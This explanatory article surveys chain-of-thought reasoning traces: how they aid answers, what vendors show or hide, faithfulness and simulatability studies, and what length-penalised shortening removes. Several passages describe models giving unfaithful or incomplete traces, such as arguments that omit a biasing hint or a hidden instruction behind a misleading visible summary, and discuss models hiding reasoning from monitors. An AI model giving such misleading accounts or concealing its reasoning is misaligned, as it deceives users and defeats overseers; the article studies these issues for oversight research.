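# Reasoning traces as explanations of AI answers and actions, and what is lost when they are shortened

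## What a reasoning trace is and what users see of it

A reasoning trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. For a mathematics problem, the trace may contain a calculation, a check and a second attempt. For a programming task, it may contain a guess about the cause of a fault and a plan for testing it. This text helps to produce the answer. People also read it, in full or in summary, to learn why the model gave that answer, but researchers disagree about whether it is suitable for that purpose. This matters in practice because long traces are slow and expensive to produce, and developers are working to shorten them. Most users of the best-known products never see the trace itself.

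### How writing first can change the answer

A language model produces text one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, and selects one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Each step passes through a fixed number of layers of calculation, which limits how many operations can build on one another before the model has to produce a token.

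Writing out intermediate results loosens that limit, because each result becomes input to every later step. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462 and writes down the remainder, 147. It divides 462 by 147 and writes down 21, then divides 147 by 21 and finds no remainder, so the answer is 21. Each division after the first uses a remainder that is already in the text. Without a trace, the model would have to do all three divisions before writing the first digit of its answer.

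In symbols, let q stand for the question, r for the trace and a for the answer. The model first draws a trace with probability P(r | q) and then an answer with probability P(a | q, r). The overall chance of a given answer is therefore

P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) · P(a | q, r),

where the sum runs over every trace the model could write. If P(a | q, r) changes with r, the trace affects the answer. If it stays nearly the same whatever r contains, the model would have given that answer anyway. Nothing in the formula requires r to be a true account of how the answer came about: a trace can affect the answer by routes that its wording does not describe.

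How much a model depends on its trace varies with the problem. The standard designs behind today's leading models cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them out, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A model can complete short sequences inside its layers without writing any text.

### From prompting to training

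At first, people obtained traces through the wording of the prompt. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put a few worked examples, with the steps written out, before the question, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that just telling the model to think step by step could have a similar effect without examples.

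In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to make use of its trace through reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rates the results, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, an examination for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Because these are different models, the gap does not isolate the effect of the trace. However, OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose steadily as it spent more computation on reasoning before answering.

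Traces that a model learns to write through reinforcement learning differ in kind from those a chat model writes when prompted. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons. First, a chat model writes its steps for the user, so they have to meet the same standards of helpfulness and harmlessness as the rest of its reply. Reinforcement learning leaves the trace free of those demands, and OpenAI compares it to private thought, which nobody punishes. Second, the training searches for the traces that are most useful in reaching a high-scoring answer. OpenAI expects both features to make traces informative to a reader, at least in principle. But the reward depends on the answer, and it does not increase when the trace accurately describes how the model got there.

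Long traces are now routine. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, says they run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Customers can turn reasoning up or down with an "effort" setting, but on several Claude models they cannot switch it off. Models that work as agents, using tools over several steps, also reason between actions. In an example from *Thinking Mode*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's guide to its V4 models, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes that it needs the date, calls a tool to get it, works out in a second piece of trace which day tomorrow is, and then requests the forecast.

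### Generated, stored and displayed text

"The trace" may mean the text the model generated, the copy a company keeps, or the text on the user's screen. These can be very different, as an invented example shows.

A traveller asks a booking assistant for a hotel near the station in Lyon for under €120. The travel agency has given the assistant a standing instruction, which the traveller cannot see, to favour partner hotels. The model generates 600 words in which it compares three hotels, makes and corrects an error in one hotel's tourist tax, notes that Hotel A is both the cheapest and the nearest, refers to the instruction about partners, and chooses Hotel B. The agency's records hold a short summary and all 600 words in encrypted form, which the agency's staff cannot read. The traveller sees "Comparing hotels by price and distance from the station", followed by a recommendation of Hotel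 B.

A traveller who takes that line as the explanation will conclude that Hotel B was chosen for its price and distance, but the generated text gives a different reason. An employee who opens the records a month later will learn no more than the traveller did.

The storage in this example is based on real systems. Anthropic sends the full trace to the customer as an encrypted string. The customer's software returns the string with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning to customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes encrypted "thought signatures" that serve the same purpose for Gemini models.

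Storage also affects what the model can use later. Older Claude models lose the traces from earlier turns of a conversation when the user sends a new message, while newer ones keep them. DeepSeek ignores earlier traces unless the model used a tool along the way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists preserving reasoning from one request to the next among the features of the company's current models. Suppose the traveller now asks, "Why Hotel B?" If the earlier trace is gone, the model has only the visible conversation and its instructions to go on. Its reply will be a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of an answer written after the answer, and the model will have written it without the original working.

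### What the main products display

The companies document what they return through their APIs, which other firms' software uses to send requests to a model. The firm that builds an app on an API then chooses how much of the returned text to show. OpenAI has also released models, called gpt-oss, that anyone can download and run, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives separate advice to the people who run them.

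| Developer and models | Raw trace | Other text on offer | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | Never returned | Summary, or progress updates only | Nothing on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; a summary on those two and earlier ones |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Never returned | Summary; separate commentary messages | No summary unless the customer requests one |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 | Not returned | Summary | No summary unless the customer requests one |
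| DeepSeek, V4 | Returned beside the answer | None needed | Raw trace |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Open to whoever runs the model | Summary, if the operator makes one | The operator decides |

Google and OpenAI have not restored the raw trace in their newer models. Google describes the same summaries in a later edition of its guide, which uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in its examples. OpenAI mentions no change in how reasoning is displayed when it describes the new features of GPT-6.

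At Anthropic, a second model writes the summary of the reasoning trace, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The summary therefore played no part in producing the answer, however accurate it is. Summaries may also be filtered. OpenAI describes a summarising model, used in both ChatGPT and the API, that reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content from reaching the user. On several recent Claude models, a user's request to print the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused.

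A Claude agent can write a short note before using a tool, about what it has just found and what it will do next. Anthropic describes these progress updates as written for the person watching, and keeps them separate from the reasoning. A customer can display the updates while the reasoning stays hidden, but even then receives a summary of each note. The updates also become less frequent at higher effort and in long chains of tool use, when an observer would have most to follow. OpenAI has a similar category, "commentary", for messages that a model sends before it has finished. A user could easily mistake such messages for the reasoning itself.

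### Why companies hide the raw trace

When OpenAI launched o1, it decided not to show users the raw trace, partly because of how it wanted to monitor the model. The company argued that if traces are legible and faithful, its staff can use them to "read the mind" of the model and look, for instance, for signs that it is manipulating a user. That only works if the model can write freely, so OpenAI would not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. Such a trace might contain things the company did not want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer and by showing users a summary.

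The monitoring argument is an argument against polishing the trace. It supports hiding the trace only if publication would create pressure to polish it. The Frontier Model Forum explicitly assumes that it would, and declines to recommend public disclosure of traces so that developers can put faithfulness first without outside pressure to sanitise them. The assumption is reasonable, but without disclosure outsiders have to rely on the developer's own account of what the traces contain.

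Practice varied after o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace. The next generation, Claude 4, returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, and Anthropic's latest models omit even the summary unless a customer requests it. OpenAI continued to provide only summaries for o3 and o4-mini, and its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason.

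The reasons for restricting access to traces have shifted too. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* emphasizes distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The company worries that a rival could use Claude's traces to copy its abilities without copying the safeguards against misuse. It adds that traces can contain private information, which encryption protects if someone shares or leaks a conversation. OpenAI cannot hide anything in gpt-oss from whoever runs the model. It makes the raw trace available for analysis and safety research but tells operators to keep it from end users, because the trace might contain harmful material or reveal the operator's own instructions, as with the partner hotels in Lyon. DeepSeek's practice shows that these restrictions are not technically necessary.

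### The trace as working and as explanation

A reasoning trace is part of the process that produces an answer, and it works in that role if it improves the answer. People also read the trace as an explanation, which succeeds if it leaves them with an accurate understanding of the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, observe that people often treat traces as "provenance explanations", or accounts of where an answer came from. Developers encourage this to some degree. Google, for example, advises programmers who get an unexpected result to study the summary of the model's thoughts to see how it reached its conclusion.

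Judging a trace in this second role requires three separate measures. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the trace reflects what determined the answer. *Completeness* is how fully it states the factors that mattered. *Plausibility* is how convincing a reader finds it, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice chemistry question fifty times and picks C almost every time. The experimenter then adds a line to the question: "My professor thinks it is B." Now the model mostly picks B, and its traces contain arguments for B based on the strength of chemical bonds, with no mention of the professor. A student might find one of these traces persuasive, so it is plausible, but it is unfaithful because it presents chemistry as the only reason for an answer that the added line changed. The student would need to see the runs without that line to discover this. OpenAI uses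 the same logic in what it calls intervention evaluations, which change one thing in the model's surroundings and check whether a reader of the trace can find evidence of the change. If the trace had included the professor's influence but left out another factor that affected the answer, such as the order of the options, it would have been faithful in what it reported but incomplete.

People who study and build these systems take three broad positions on the trace. Those who want to keep it, including OpenAI's researchers on monitoring, consider it an imperfect explanation that is useful enough to protect. Sceptics such as Palod and colleagues think it may help a model reach its answer, but that people are wrong to read it as an account of how the model did so. Engineers who work on efficiency see it as extra computation to be cut as far as the accuracy of the answers allows.

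## The case for reading the trace as an explanation

People who want to keep the trace claim that on hard problems the written steps help cause the answer, that an ordinary reader can check those steps, and that reading them helps people predict how the model will answer a similar question. They do not claim that the trace is a full record of what the model did. The claim about causes rests mainly on how the models are built. Researchers have tested the claim about prediction directly and found that reading the trace does help, though less than one would think from the headline figures.

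### Why hard problems need written steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why reasoning may appear in a trace. A model may need to write out its reasoning to complete the task, or it may simply tend to do so, even on tasks it could complete without writing. A reader can rely more on the trace when the model needs to write, because later training could weaken a mere tendency or teach the model to suppress it.

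A model can complete only a limited number of steps before it writes a token. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information from a higher layer can return to a lower one only through a token the model has written. Longer lines of reasoning therefore have to go through the trace, which Korbak and colleagues describe as a form of working memory.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculation that a model can complete between one readable point and the next. To estimate it, they break the calculation into simple operations on at most two numbers each, and count how many have to happen one after another. Adding four numbers takes three additions but only two steps, because the first two additions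 can run side by side. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, they put the depth at no more than

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, that comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, so a longer prompt barely extends the reasoning that the model can do in silence. Writing extends it much further, since each new token begins another pass through the layers: a trace of 500 tokens allows up to 500 passes in sequence.

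The figure is an upper limit. It doesn't measure how much of that capacity a model uses, or how hard a question has to be before the model must write out its reasoning. The limit seems fairly stable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a related measure has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. But a newer model may fit more reasoning into the same number of steps, and Korbak and colleagues accept that fewer tasks will require a trace as models get better at reasoning silently.

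A change in model design could weaken the argument much faster. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text, instead of its logarithm, in a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next. Some experimental models feed their internal states back in as input without turning them into words. This allows far longer stretches of reasoning that nobody can read, unless researchers find a way to translate those states.

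Experiments on existing models suggest that the difference between hard and easy questions is real. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find when DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b had settled on an answer. On easy factual recall questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before a reader of the text could, while the model kept writing as if the question were still open. On difficult multi-step science questions, the reasoning looked genuine. Passages of backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also detected a large shift in the model's expected answer, so those passages are worth a reader's attention.

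A model that needs to write out its reasoning could still, in principle, make it unreadable to people by giving ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly avoid this because they first learned from human writing and still use words much as people do. They also concede that a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest silently. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the trace is better thought of less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. Such a trace can hold enough information to monitor a model without holding everything, and METR reports that its experiments suggest it might.

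### Steps in the reader's language

Something can help cause an answer without explaining it. Like the trace, the numbers inside the model's layers help cause its answer, but they would mean nothing to a patient who wants to know why the model suspects heart disease. The trace has the advantage of being written in sentences the patient can read.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that understanding an AI system requires more than knowing which concepts are active inside it. If a researcher finds that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole sentence is ambiguous until the researcher knows whether the model treats it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Researchers struggle to recover this information with methods that look inside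 the model. A trace is, in Chalmers's term, "pre-interpreted". It consists of sentences, and it may also mark them as suppositions, beliefs or goals with words such as "assume", "probably" or "the aim is".

Chalmers says the trace counts as a sort of self-interpretation if those sentences match the model's internal reasoning. At best, it could serve as a running log of what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to do. He thinks current traces fall well short of this because they are often unfaithful and probably leave out a great deal. The idea also applies only to models that use traces to reason. If a model can answer without a trace and someone asks it for one anyway, there is even less reason to expect the trace to reflect its internal reasoning.

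Where the trace does set out the working, a reader can check a step without knowing how the model was built. In the earlier calculation of a common divisor, anyone can confirm that dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147. A step in a medical or legal trace may need an expert, but the expert is still checking a written claim. A reader can also dispute a mistake, or supply a fact the model lacked and ask again, which is much harder to do with only the answer.

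*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is how easily a person can follow the text, from coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer the text contains. Someone reading a trace as an explanation needs both, because a trace that is easy to follow can still leave out a decisive step.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the training reward depends on the answer, so it does not ensure that the steps are valid. Defenders of the trace can fairly reply that a reader has a chance of catching an invalid step if the model writes it down. But checking the steps does not show whether the model relied on them, so a reader who confirms every line may still be wrong about why the model answered as it did.

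Developers can train models to make their premises easier to find. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models to restate the problem, list the facts they would use, write a plan, and then refer back to all of these as they reasoned. At the end, the models assessed their own work and gave a confidence score from 0 to 10. They followed this format almost every time. A reader can start with the list of facts when looking for a wrong premise, or with the score when deciding how far to trust the answer. Another AI model judged these traces clearer than ordinary ones, which is weaker evidence than a test on people.

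### Predicting the next answer

A good explanation also helps the reader predict other cases. If a bank refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason, the applicant will expect a different decision after a large pay rise. If the bank refuses again, the applicant has grounds to doubt the explanation.

When the decision-maker is an AI model, this test is called simulatability. It measures how well an observer who has read the explanation can predict the model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the answer to the question the explanation is about, from counterfactual simulation, in which the observer predicts the answer to a changed version of it. Forward simulation can be too easy, because the explanation may reveal the answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the counterfactual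 test to explanations in free-form language, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*.

The main positive evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They used seven public datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They turned each entry into a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A model answered the question and explained its answer. Another model, the predictor, then saw a similar case and predicted the first model's answer to it, once without the explanation and once with it.

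The similar cases came from the same datasets. In the six datasets that describe people, each similar case differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Earlier researchers had often created the similar case by inserting random words into the original or having a model edit it, which could produce patients whose details made no medical sense. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five predictors.

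Their measure is normalized simulatability gain. Applied to a trace, it is

(accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace).

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without the trace and 79% of the time with it. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Out of 100 predictions, 30 are wrong without the trace and 21 are wrong with it, so the trace removes 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean that the trace allowed perfect prediction, and a gain of 0 would mean that it didn't change the predictor's accuracy. A negative gain would mean that the trace made the predictor less accurate.

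All 18 models' explanations helped. The gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, as in these examples:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

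These figures are for explanations that the models addressed to the user. Mayne and colleagues could test traces only from the six Qwen 3 models, because the eight commercial models' traces were hidden and the four Gemma 3 models are not reasoning models. The Qwen 3 traces also helped, but less than the explanations did.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, provide more direct evidence about traces. They applied the same measure to three small open models and found gains of 29.8% to 38.4% before any training to shorten the traces. The diabetes questions are the strongest example. The traces of one model, Olmo3-7B, listed blood glucose as the deciding factor. The model predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range, and no diabetes for 99% of the others. Someone who read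 one of its traces would therefore have had a good idea of its answer for the next patient.

No explanation could have brought these scores to 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For the three models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have scored only 64% to 73%. The traces therefore produced roughly half of the possible gain.

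The averages call for some caution, because readers of a trace seem to learn mainly which differences will leave the model's answer unchanged. Without an explanation, the predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues predicted a change too often. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a different answer in 35% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, and the explanation cut this to 18%. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the answer did change, the trace made predictions worse by two or three percentage points. Knowing which differences don't matter is useful, but a patient is more likely to ask what would have led to a different answer.

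The explanations may also depend less on the model's knowledge of itself than their scores suggest. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This made predictions worse for all five families, so the models' own explanations did contain something extra, but the difference was small. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Any capable model defending the same answer could provide most of what helped the predictor.

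The average gain was 43% on the diabetes questions but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, and some explanations failed badly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictors may have been wrong without them too.

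*Self-CTRL* (2026) points out that this measure counts only what an explanation tells an observer beyond what they could already have guessed. If training makes a model easier to predict in general, accuracy without the explanation rises and the gain can fall. In the example above, a rise from 70% to 75% in accuracy without the trace would reduce the gain from 0.30 to 0.16, even if the trace were as clear as before and the reader still predicted correctly 79% of the time.

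Models rather than people made all the predictions in these two studies. Some evidence supports using models in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research that found simulatability scores rose along with people's judgments of how useful an explanation was. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the task to both people and models, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

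A person can predict a model's answers well and still be wrong about what causes them. Suppose a model's traces give fever as the reason it recommends urgent care, but the recommendation actually depends on the word "hospital", which usually appears in the same records. Someone who believes the traces will predict well until a record contains only one of the two. Simulatability is therefore evidence of faithfulness, though not proof, and the evidence is stronger when the test cases vary in many ways.

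### What accuracy-only shortening can remove

If a trace can help readers in these ways, how developers shorten it matters. Naive truncation means cutting or shortening traces while checking only accuracy and the number of tokens saved. Sun and colleagues observe that researchers studying accuracy and efficiency typically treat the trace as a way to improve performance and overlook that people can use it to audit the model.

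A simple training score shows where this leads:

score = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens in the trace).

The last part is a length penalty, and λ sets its strength. A 20-token sentence that has no effect on the answer adds 20λ to the penalty, so training will push the model to leave it out, even if a reader would have learned a lot from it. The sentence might state an assumption, a rejected alternative, a doubt or an outside influence.

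Here is an invented example. A 61-year-old former smoker tells a medical assistant that she has had a dry cough for six weeks. She takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and her pharmacist suspects the tablets. She asks what is causing the cough. The model writes six lines:

1. Lisinopril commonly causes a dry cough.
2. She doesn't say when she started taking it. I'll assume it was before the cough began.
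3. Asthma and acid reflux are also possible, but she mentions no wheezing or heartburn.
4. Her pharmacist suspects the tablets, which makes me lean further that way.
5. I'm not certain. A cough this long in a former smoker may need a chest X-ray.
6. The most likely cause is lisinopril, and she should ask her doctor about changing it.

The assistant tells her that lisinopril is the most likely cause and that she should ask her doctor about a different drug. A trace shortened to lines 1 and 6 leads to the same answer, so an accuracy test would score the two traces equally. The shorter one would cost about a third as much to generate.

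| What she might ask | Full trace | Shortened trace |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you suspect the tablets? | They commonly cause a dry cough | The same |
| Does it matter when I started taking them? | Yes, the answer assumes it was before the cough | No answer |
| Did you consider anything else? | Asthma and reflux, with a reason for setting each aside | No answer |
| Did my pharmacist's opinion affect what you said? | Yes, it counted in favour of the tablets | No answer |
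| How sure are you? | Not certain, and an X-ray may be necessary | No answer |

Leaving out this assumption could do harm. If she started the tablets a month after the cough began, they cannot have caused it. She or her doctor would spot the problem at once in the full trace, but with the shortened one they would have no reason to think the date mattered. The loss would also show up in a test of simulatability. Someone with the shortened trace would probably predict the same answer for a second patient who differed only in when she started the tablets.

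The shortened trace contains nothing false, but it gives only one of the real reasons, so the main loss is completeness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar distinction about experiments with planted hints, arguing that a trace can omit a hint without being unfaithful.

Lines 2 to 5 may help explain the model's behaviour even if the answer is the same without them, because a check that makes no difference in one case may make a difference in another. The model checked for signs of asthma and found none. If the patient had mentioned wheezing, the same line might have changed the answer. A sceptic might object that the lines did not cause this answer, so a reader who took them for reasons was mistaken. That would be right if this patient's question were the only one that mattered.

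Accuracy tests can easily miss the value of such checks. If considering alternatives prevents one wrong answer in every 200, losing the habit would lower accuracy by half a percentage point. On a test of 500 questions, the score of a model that gets about 90% right will often vary by more than a point by chance, so the developers probably wouldn't notice the loss.

When training shortens the trace, the reader also cannot tell whether a model that no longer mentions asthma still uses that information without writing it down or has stopped using it. If it has stopped, it has skipped an important reasoning step, which Korbak and colleagues warn a length penalty might cause.

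### Why a longer trace may explain no better

The example shows that accuracy should not be the only test of a shortened trace, but it does not show that people should prefer long traces. The full trace was useful because each line gave the patient different information. If the model had restated line 1 four times, the trace would still have had six lines but explained no more than the short version.

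Real traces contain a lot of this sort of text. Boppana and colleagues stopped their models once the probes indicated a settled answer, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions with similar accuracy. A reader would have missed little of the reasoning that led to the answer. On the harder questions the saving was at most 30%.

The evidence on prediction points the same way. The Qwen 3 traces that Mayne and colleagues tested averaged 722 words, and the explanations that beat them averaged 135. This is probably because the researchers had asked for an explanation of the answer, which directs the model to the factors that mattered, while a trace mixes those with everything else. They also found that longer hidden traces from eight commercial models went with explanations that helped a predictor very slightly less. Harder questions may account for that, since they could lead to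 longer traces and also be harder to predict, but there was no sign that longer traces helped. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found cases in which training cut traces by 40% to 65% without reducing the gain.

Long traces are also tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), models were most accurate on a set of questions about time when trained on traces from DeepSeek's R1 model, but people rated those traces the least interpretable of the types they saw and the most demanding to follow. In the user study for *ReTrace* (2025), participants given raw traces searched for the answer and then worked hard to verify it. With a visual guide to the trace, they could pick out its strategies and redundant steps and judge whether the reasoning as a whole was sound. Sun and colleagues' structured traces were slightly shorter than ordinary ones, and their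 AI judge still rated them clearer.

A better criterion would therefore be whether a shorter trace still lets people answer the questions they are likely to have. Supporters of the trace disagree about whether to reward models for meeting it. Mayne and colleagues suggest that normalized simulatability gain could be used as a training incentive. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* advises against training on its scores for legibility and coverage, because a model may learn to score well without having the quality the scores are meant to measure. In the medical example, a model rewarded for stating doubts could learn to add "I'm not certain" to every trace, and the patient could not tell when the model was actually unsure. Until there is evidence that such training leaves traces honest, developers would do better to shorten them by other means and use these measures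 to check the result.

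## The case against reading the trace as an explanation

Defenders of the trace accept that it leaves things out. Sceptics think this matters more than defenders allow, because someone who has only the trace cannot tell whether it omits a detail or the real reason for the answer. Sceptics disagree about how to treat the trace. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, would accept it as an explanation, or part of one, once researchers have tested it against what the model actually does. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, want people to stop looking for reasoning in it.

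### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues accept a trace that simplifies the model's calculations, as long as it identifies the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They set four conditions.

*Causal relevance* means that each step affects the answer. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would leave the model's answer unchanged. In one example, a model explains why √144 is 12, and still answers 12 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12".

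*Causal dependence* means that the answer comes from the reasoning. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. Its trace correctly works out that the third side is 13 cm. But the prompt also contains a false line giving the perimeter as 32 cm, and the model copies that number without mentioning the line. The answer doesn't depend on the geometry in the trace, even though the geometry is correct.

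*Completeness* has its earlier meaning, limited to the factors critical to the answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation while it added 36 and 59. Alongside ordinary addition, the model used something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup. Since the model gave this account afterwards, the example is better evidence about post-hoc explanations than about traces.

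*Soundness* means that the steps meet the standards of good reasoning. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found traces in which a model made a mistake and later corrected it without saying so. When finding a triangle's perimeter, it might calculate the third side as 16 cm and then write that it is adding a side of 13 cm. The final answer of 30 cm is right, but a reader who used the calculated 16 cm would get 33 cm.

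Barez and colleagues say soundness isn't strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately, but they also include it among the four conditions they call jointly necessary. The first claim is more convincing. If a model misreads a blood test and its trace records the misreading, the trace explains the wrong diagnosis well.

People often give plausible but mistaken accounts of their own decisions, so they might fail these conditions too. Barez and colleagues give three reasons to hold models to them anyway. First, in important matters, investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while developers often use traces without any such check. Second, training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its aims out of the trace. Third, researchers can examine a model's internal activity in a way that would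 be neither legal nor decent with a person, so a higher standard is at least achievable.

### One written sequence, many simultaneous calculations

Barez and colleagues expect traces to fail these conditions because of how Transformers work. Within each pass, many components process the same input at once. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model might recognise a memorised fact, place the numbers in the eight times table and compute the division at the same time. The trace can present only one sequence of steps, perhaps a long division. In a study of Llama-2 7B, a small open model, Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues found several such pathways running together during step-by-step reasoning. They concluded that the written version at best shows selected parts of the calculation, and often loses information.

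Models also have backup pathways that can take over when researchers block one, which interpretability researchers call the Hydra effect. Barez and colleagues use this to explain why deleting a step often leaves the answer unchanged. But it also makes the deletion test harder to interpret than they suggest, because a step like "144 = 12 × 12" might have contributed to the answer even though the model could manage without it.

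The argument from parallel calculation is strongest for problems a model can solve in a single pass. On longer problems, where the model has to write out its steps, the written order reflects a real order in the calculation. Barez and colleagues accept that traces may be more faithful on hard tasks for this reason, and they want researchers to find out which tasks those are. They also acknowledge that most of the evidence about internal pathways comes from small models.

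### How much research relies on traces

To find out whether researchers take unfaithfulness seriously, Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that mention chain-of-thought reasoning in their abstracts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o read up to 12,000 characters of extracts from each paper and assign it one of five levels. Papers at the lowest level made no claim about traces as explanations. Those at the second level used words such as "interpretable" only as framing, and those at the third presented traces to people as explanations but didn't rely on them for their results.

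The top two levels were for papers whose claims would fail if traces did not reflect what happens inside the model. Some relied on traces in their methods, for example by reading them to diagnose a model's errors (18.6%). Others relied on them for safety or to justify deploying a system (3.1%). Together they were 21.7% of the sample, and their monthly share did not decline. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers were in these two levels. One kind of system in these medical papers estimates the likelihood of lung cancer from a chest scan and gives step-by-step reasons, which its developers present as a reason to trust it.

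The overall figure is probably too high. A person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two classifications were within one level for 80 of them. But the person gave a lower level to 10 papers that GPT-4o had placed in the top two, mostly because those papers used traces in their methods without claiming that the traces explained anything. At its overall rate, GPT-4o would have placed about 22 of the 100 papers in the top two levels, so the person probably rejected nearly half of them. That would lower the share to about 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed. The medical figure is more reliable because Barez and colleagues checked the papers in high-stakes fields further, partly by hand, though 35 papers is a small sample.

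### Traces that help without meaning what they appear to mean

Barez and colleagues want people to test traces before relying on them. Kambhampati and colleagues question the assumption that traces have a meaning people can read. They accept that models do better when they write before answering, but argue that this text, which they call intermediate tokens, can help without meaning anything to a person. It may look like human working because the model learned from human working, and readers cannot count on the resemblance. They exclude tool calls from the claim, since a request to run a program has to mean something outside the model. They also do not object to research on how the tokens help the model itself.

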